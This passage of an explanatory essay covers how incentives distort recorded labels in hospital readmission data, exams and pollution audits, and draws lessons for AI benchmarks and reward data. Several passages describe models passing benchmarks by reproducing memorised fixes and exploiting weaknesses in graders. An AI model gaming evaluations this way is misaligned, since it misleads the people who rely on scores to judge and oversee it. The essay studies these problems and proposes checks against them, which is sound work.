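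OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that a programmer could not have guessed from the description. Others checked for features that the description did not mention.

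The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model, where we should expect faults to be most common, as they were in SWE-Gym. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks also have faults.

A high score on such a benchmark is harder to interpret than a middling one, because near the top of the scale the benchmark partly rewards having seen the answers. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. To score much higher, it would have to meet requirements that the task descriptions don't contain, either through lucky guesses or by remembering the original programmers' fixes, which have been public for years. OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of those fixes or details of the tasks.

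OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmark its customers trust. However, anyone can inspect the tasks, and the faults OpenAI described resemble those that outside researchers have found in similar benchmarks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI that draws partly on private code, which models are less likely to have seen.

No single benchmark has replaced the old one. For coding, Artificial Analysis now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 in its index, and it already lists earlier versions of both as legacy tests. Replacing tests often leaves less time for answers to leak and for developers to learn a test's quirks. But it also makes progress harder to track, because there may be no 2025 score to compare with a score from 2026.

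### Readmission as a benchmark task

Some benchmarks take their labels from institutions that had a stake in those labels long before they were used to test AI. Michael Wornow and colleagues at Stanford University released EHRSHOT in 2023 to test how well medical models learn from a few examples. It contains 15 prediction tasks and the health records of 6,739 Stanford patients. One task is to predict, at the end of the day a patient is discharged, whether the patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The task excludes patients who return on the day they were discharged.

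This sounds like Medicare's measure, but it labels some patients differently.

| What happens within 30 days | Medicare's measure | EHRSHOT |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission at Stanford | Readmitted | Readmitted |
| Emergency admission to an unrelated hospital | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
| Planned admission at Stanford for chemotherapy | Not readmitted | Readmitted |
| Emergency visit, then home | Not readmitted | Not readmitted |

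The second row may apply to many patients, since about a quarter of US readmissions are to a different hospital. The issue in the third row can make the task easier without making a model more useful, as planned returns probably did in the Taiwanese study.

The penalty probably distorts this benchmark less than Medicare's data, because many of the patients are too young for Medicare and others have illnesses that the penalty doesn't cover. But Stanford's doctors decide whether to admit a returning patient, so the label reflects their decision as well as the patient's need for care.

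A high score on EHRSHOT's readmission task would show that a model can rank patients by the chance that Stanford's records contain another admission within 30 days. If the model had seen only a few examples, the score would also show that it had learned something useful from earlier records. The task is a fair test of these abilities, which EHRSHOT was designed to measure. A high score would not show that the model can find the patients who most need help after discharge, because a model can score well against a distorted label for the wrong reasons.

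Comparisons between models can be affected too. The Stanford team released a model it had trained on the records of about 2.6 million of the university's patients. That model could learn both how illnesses develop and how Stanford records them, while a rival trained elsewhere had no chance to learn Stanford's recording practices. If the Stanford model scores higher on the readmission task, that result alone doesn't show how much of its lead would remain at another hospital. A gain in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 might come entirely from recognising scheduled chemotherapy, in which case a nurse who used the higher-scoring model to plan her calls would reach no more of the patients who are about to fall ill at home.

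## How can distorted labels be detected and corrected?

The cheapest methods reuse existing records. A developer can count outcomes more broadly, or compare them with a measure that carries no reward or penalty for the recorder. These methods can reveal a distortion, but measuring its size usually requires rechecking a sample of cases, which costs more. The most expensive remedy is to change who records the outcome or how they are rewarded for it.

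### Count every kind of return

A label resists reclassification if it covers every category a case could be moved between. Suppose a developer marks a heart-failure patient as "returned" if she comes back within 30 days as an inpatient, under observation or for an emergency visit. The hospital's choice among the three then has no effect on the label. The developer needs outpatient bills as well as inpatient ones, but nobody has to collect new data.

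CMS already publishes such a measure, excess days in acute care, which counts the days a patient spends in any of the three settings within 30 days of discharge, excluding planned readmissions. According to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*, a review of the heart-failure version, the developers combined the three because reporting them separately encourages hospitals to relabel readmissions as observation.

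| What happens on day 12 | Counts as a readmission | Days in acute care |
|---|---|---|
| A four-day inpatient stay | Yes | 4 |
| 40 hours under observation | No | 2 |
| An emergency visit, then home | No | 1 |

A hospital's score is its predicted days in acute care minus its expected days, per 100 discharges. For heart failure between July 2016 and June 2019, the median score among hospitals with at least 25 admissions was 2.3. A tenth of these hospitals scored above 36.3, meaning their patients spent, on average, over a third of a day more in acute care than expected.

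CMS revised the measure in 2026. According to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), the heart-attack, heart-failure and pneumonia versions will now include patients in private Medicare Advantage plans and cover two years of data instead of three. The first revised scores will use records from July 2024 to June 2026. The risk adjustment will use individual diagnosis codes instead of broad groups. CMS also added a version for diabetes, which starts with records from July 2025. CMS did not change how it counts days.

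Hospitals have less reason to distort this measure than the readmission rate. Its reporting programme cuts a hospital's annual payment increase by a quarter for failing to submit data, but the cut doesn't depend on the results. The scores are public, though, so a hospital's reputation is still at stake. Researchers can compare the two published measures to find hospitals with few readmissions but many excess days, which may be relabelling their returning patients.

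The comparison is too noisy to establish that a particular hospital distorted its labels. When its developers split each hospital's heart-failure patients into two random halves and scored both, the correlation between the halves' scores was 0.53 for hospitals with at least 25 admissions and 0.70 for those with at least 300. An AI developer who wants labels should therefore derive them from the patients' bills rather than the hospital's score.

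Widening the outcome does not fix selection either, because the count still starts from an inpatient discharge. Sheehy and colleagues cite a forecast that the use of independent surgery centres would grow by 25% between 2019 and 2029, and operations there do not start the count. CMS is working on this gap, and its panel summary (CMS, 2026) describes a proposed excess-days measure for surgery centres and hospital outpatient departments.

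Including more patients can matter as much as broadening the outcome. In *Association of Inclusion of Medicare Advantage Patients in Hospitals’ Risk-Standardized Readmission Rates*, adding patients in private Medicare plans changed whether 635 of 2,820 hospitals (23%) would be penalised for at least one of three conditions. Almost equal numbers of hospitals gained and lost a penalty, so the change would not have shown up in the national average.

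The same approach works for an AI agent that handles complaints. If the supplier can close a case and open a new one, the label should record whether the customer got in touch again within 30 days for any reason. This will include some customers with unrelated questions, just as a count of all hospital returns includes patients with a harmless rash. Recording each kind of return in a separate column lets later users narrow the label. Similarly, a leaderboard should publish every version's score along with the best one.

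### Hold the recording format fixed

When a form or a code set changes, an analyst can cut the newer records down to what the older format could hold, as Ody's team did by keeping only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. This requires little more than computing time, but it assumes that the part kept means the same in both periods. If hospitals changed which illnesses they listed first once claims had room for 25 diagnoses, the first nine would no longer be comparable.

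AI developers can test more directly by keeping a few hundred old answers and grading them again whenever the rating instructions, the grading model or the tests change. The answers are identical, so any shift in their average grade beyond ordinary variation must come from the grading. But a fixed set can miss a weakness in the grading that only newer models exploit, so it needs some recent answers too. Similarly, developers can run last year's model in this year's benchmark setup before calculating any progress.

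### Compare with something the incentive does not reach

If recorded outcomes improve while a closely related, unrewarded outcome stays the same, the records have probably become less accurate. Recorded outcomes can also be compared with those from institutions outside the scheme or with records from before it began.

| Comparison | What has to hold | Difficulty in the readmission data |
|---|---|---|
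| An outcome that earns the recorder nothing | It would normally move with the recorded outcome, and staff can't easily alter it | Death rates among inpatients depend on whom hospitals admit |
| Exempt institutions | They would have followed the same trend | Many exempt hospitals are small, rural and paid differently |
| Earlier records | Nothing else changed at the same time | Payment audits and a longer claim form arrived within about a year of the law |

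The best comparison outcomes take effort to produce. Blood transfusions served well as a check on recorded anaemia because a hospital can't add one just by editing a record. An outcome stops being useful as a check once someone starts paying for it, so there is a case for keeping at least one good measure out of every payment scheme.

A developer collecting reward data can assign the stake at random, which hospital researchers could not do. Suppose one group of raters is paid for each accepted judgement and another by the hour, and each group judges 2,000 pairs of answers. If the first group picks the longer answer 58% of the time and the second 54%, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such trials. The developer would then know that the payment scheme affects the labels, and in which direction, but not which group is right, since hourly raters may be careless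 in other ways.

Benchmark users can compare a model's score on the public questions with its score on new, unpublished questions of the same kind. A large drop suggests that the model learned the public questions, provided the new ones are equally hard. To check that they are, users need people, or models that can't have seen either set, to answer both.

### Look for scores that bunch at a threshold

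People who fudge a record often stop once it reaches the required value. This happened in New York when teachers scored high-school exit exams at their students' own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found systematic manipulation of scores just below the pass marks. The working-paper version, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016), estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of scores near the cut-offs.

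To measure such bunching, an analyst fits a smooth curve to the scores well away from the pass mark and uses the curve to predict how many scores should fall near the mark. Suppose the curve predicts 500 students in the five marks below the pass mark, but there are only 300, and there are about 200 more than predicted just above it. Teachers then probably raised the scores of about 40% of the students who would have narrowly failed. The method doesn't require re-marking any exam papers. But it can't identify which 200 students received the extra marks, so it can correct a pass rate but not an individual label.

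Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score also raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. A model trained to predict graduation from exam scores would therefore learn partly from real graduations that the inflation had caused.

Results bunch just past a threshold only if recorders know the threshold and can aim for it. A hospital can't easily aim for an excess readmission ratio just below its threshold, because the ratio depends on other hospitals' results and CMS calculates it long afterwards. A smooth distribution of ratios is therefore no evidence of honest records. Thresholds in AI work are often easier to hit. If a buyer accepts only training tasks that a model solves at least 3% of the time, a cluster of tasks at exactly 3% deserves a closer look. So do clusters of ratings submitted seconds after the minimum time and clusters of benchmark results just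 above a rival's.

### Check a sample of cases again

None of these comparisons gives an error rate for the labels themselves. For that, someone has to establish what happened in a sample of individual cases. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 patients return within 30 days and the hospital records 205 of them. An auditor who knew this would calculate that the hospital records 205 / 230, or 89.1%, of returns, and could correct the recorded rate:

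20.5% / 0.891 = 23.0%

The 89.1% is hard to estimate because the 25 missed returns lie among 795 patients marked "not readmitted", so only about 3% of those labels are wrong. If the auditor checks 200 of the 795 at random, she should expect to find about six missed returns, but by chance she could easily find as few as two or as many as ten. Each one stands for about four in the whole group, so her estimate of the true readmission rate could be anywhere from 21.3% to 24.5%. That range is 3.2 points wide, while the error she wanted to measure is only 2.5 points. In a much larger group with the same error rates, she would need to check about 3,000 patients marked "not readmitted" to estimate the true rate to within half a point.

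She can get a more precise estimate by checking more of the patients who are likely to have missed returns. Suppose 100 of the 795 patients have an outpatient hospital bill within the 30 days, and 23 of the 25 missed returns are among them. If she checks all 100, plus 100 of the remaining 695, the standard error of her estimate falls from about 8.5 missed returns to 3.5 for the same amount of work. She still has to sample patients without a bill, and give each one she samples more weight, because skipping them would assume that none of them had a missed return.

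Records can also contain events that never happened. The earlier formula, q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f, allows for both missed events (r) and false entries (f). Solving it for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Even a small f matters when most cases are negative. If the hospital also falsely recorded readmissions for 1% of the patients who were not readmitted, its recorded rate would be 21.3%. Correcting only for missed readmissions would then give 23.9% instead of 23.0%. An audit therefore has to sample recorded positives as well as negatives.

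The formula corrects benchmark scores in the same way. Suppose a model passes 70% of coding tasks, and an audit finds that the tests reject 10% of its correct fixes and accept 7% of its wrong ones. Its true success rate is (0.70 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.07), or 76%. The auditor has to estimate both error rates separately for each model, because the same tests may miss more of one model's mistakes than another's.

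Applying the same correction to every reward may achieve nothing. The correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides the result by another, and GRPO already removes both effects when it compares each attempt with the group's average. Developers would do better to spend the money on finding the tasks and phrases where errors cluster, so that they can repair or drop them.

Applying one correction to all institutions can also leave a ranking wrong. In the earlier example, group A had a true risk of 30% and a recorded risk of 18%, while group B had a true risk of 20% and a recorded risk of 19%. Across both groups, hospitals recorded 74% of returns. Dividing each recorded risk by 0.74 gives 24% for A and 26% for B, so B is still wrongly ranked as higher risk. The auditor needs to estimate the share of returns recorded at each hospital separately, which requires reviewing many more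 charts.

Auditors may also disagree about which label is correct. MedPAC's *Hospital short-stay policy issues* (2015) describes hospitals' appeals against auditors' findings that patients had not needed an inpatient bed. Medicare assigned the cases to 66 judges at random, so each judge should have seen a similar mix, yet the share decided in the hospital's favour ranged from 18% to 85% between judges. A developer who used one judge's rulings as the true labels would mostly be learning about that judge. It helps to have at least two people check each case without seeing the original label or each other's answer, and to report how often they agree. They should seldom disagree about whether a patient came back to hospital at all.

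### When the error rate is unknown

A developer who can't afford an audit can still work out which conclusions survive a plausible range of errors. The true rate is highest when hospitals miss as many returns as the developer thinks possible and invent none. It is lowest in the opposite case. For a recorded rate of 20.5%, this gives:

| Returns missed (r) | False entries (f) | True rate |
|---|---|---|
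| 5% to 15% | None | 21.6% to 24.1% |
| 0% to 20% | None | 20.5% to 25.6% |
| 0% to 20% | 0% to 1% | 19.7% to 25.6% |

The bounds are only as reliable as the limits chosen, which should come from measurements elsewhere, such as the share of returns under observation in national data. Bounds can settle some questions without an audit. If two hospitals record rates of 18% and 22%, and each may miss up to 15% of returns, the first hospital's true rate is at most 21.2% and the second's is at least 22%, so the first has the lower true rate. If they record 20% and 22%, the order is uncertain.

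A trend can be checked by calculating how much the share of missed returns would have to change to explain it away. If a hospital missed 4.3% of returns in the first year and 10.9% in the second, its recorded rate would fall from 22.0% to 20.5% even though the true rate was 23% in both years. A reader who finds such a rise in missed returns plausible should not count the fall as an improvement.

### Separate the recorder from the reward

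The strongest evidence that better incentives produce better records comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

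The researchers then changed the audit system for 233 of 473 plants in a two-year randomised trial, according to 3ie, which funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes. Randomly assigned auditors visited these plants for a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies rechecked some of the reports. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the fee or the rechecks had the largest effect.

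New York took a simpler approach with its exams and moved grading out of the students' own schools. The tampering appeared to end soon afterwards, according to the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*. But outside auditors can have a stake in the outcome too. Medicare's recovery auditors keep a share of what they recover, and if a judge overrules them, they return the fee but face no other penalty. MedPAC recommended basing their fees partly on how often they are overruled.

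A developer who buys reward data could copy most of the Gujarat design by assigning raters to answers at random, paying them the same whichever answer they choose, and having a second firm recheck a hidden sample. For training tasks, the developer would base payment on an independent check of the grader as well as on how often a model fails. Raters may put in less effort when their pay is flat, but careless clicking tends to produce random errors, which do less harm in training than errors that follow a pattern.

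Benchmark makers can keep some questions secret to make it harder for developers to tailor their models to the test. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, analyse a related problem, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. They recommend mixing public and private evaluation, and give a rule for spending a limited audit budget on the participants with the most room to manipulate. The rule guarantees at least 63% of what the best possible allocation would detect. The evidence comes from theory and simulations, so it is unclear how well the rule would work on real companies. Secret questions also become less useful over time, because each published score reveals a little about them and a company that runs its own model on them may keep a copy.

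Outside evaluators can investigate more if they work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

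These evaluators can see runs and failures that a company would leave out of an announcement, which addresses the selective publication of scores. Redaction brings some of that selection back. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it. The companies also still choose which evaluators get access, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial.

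### What if every fix opens a new gap?

Each wider measure may still leave institutions something else to exploit. In the heart-failure version of excess days, an emergency visit counts as one day even if it lasts 30 hours, while 30 hours under observation count as two. A hospital under pressure could keep patients in the emergency department or extend their first stay. According to the National Quality Forum (2021), the measure's developer accepted that longer stays could be one response.

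A new measure can distort an existing one. CMS has adopted a measure of emergency departments that counts patients who wait more than four hours for a bed after a doctor decides to admit them, or who spend more than eight hours in the department. Neither count includes patients under observation. When CMS asked about using the measure in its inpatient programmes, commenters warned that hospitals might move patients to observation to avoid poor scores, HFMA reports. That would also lower recorded readmissions, even if hospitals didn't intend it.

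Payment audits have already had this effect. Observation stays rose from 28 to 53 per 1,000 Medicare beneficiaries between 2006 and 2012, and MedPAC attributes much of this rise to hospitals' fear of auditors. Audits can't explain the whole rise, because one-day inpatient stays had already fallen by 10% per beneficiary before the national audit programme began in 2010.

Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, provides the test missing from the dispute over the readmission penalty by comparing neighbouring hospitals that faced different audit firms. When the share of admissions audited rose by one percentage point, hospitals admitted 2% fewer patients, and the effect lasted after the audits eased. Under a rule introduced in 2013, auditors could not challenge a stay that crossed two midnights. A patient who arrives at 11.30 on Monday night and goes home on Wednesday morning crosses two midnights,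 but one who arrives an hour later and leaves the same morning crosses only one. Shi found that hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived just after midnight, but found no evidence that those patients came back more often.

The audits therefore seem to have saved money without hurting patients, but they also changed the labels. A model trained on these records could learn that arriving after midnight lowers the risk of an inpatient stay, a pattern in the records that has nothing to do with illness.

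The objection applies most strongly to payers. A payer who adds observation stays to the readmission penalty should expect hospitals to respond. Sheehy and colleagues also expect hospitals to object, because Medicare would count these stays as admissions for the penalty but not for payment. Payers can limit the damage by committing to put less weight on the record. But a developer who counts all returns when training a model does not pay hospitals, so the wider label stays useful until someone ties payments to it.

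### A checklist for adopting an institution's records

1. Write down the true outcome in one sentence, then list the ways it could happen without entering the record.
2. Find out what the recorder gains or loses by each possible entry, and since when. Include auditors, insurers and any other scheme that uses the same record.
3. Ask for the individual events instead of an adjusted score, and build the widest label they allow.
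4. Mark the date of every change in forms, codes, counting rules and payment, and test the model separately on each side of it.
5. Compare the trend with at least one outcome that earns the recorder nothing.
6. Have people who can't see the original labels recheck a random sample of positives and negatives, and estimate the error rates separately for each institution or group that the model will compare.
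7. If that costs too much, state a range for both error rates and report which conclusions hold throughout it.
8. Keep a test set with labels from another source, and renew it when the incentives change.
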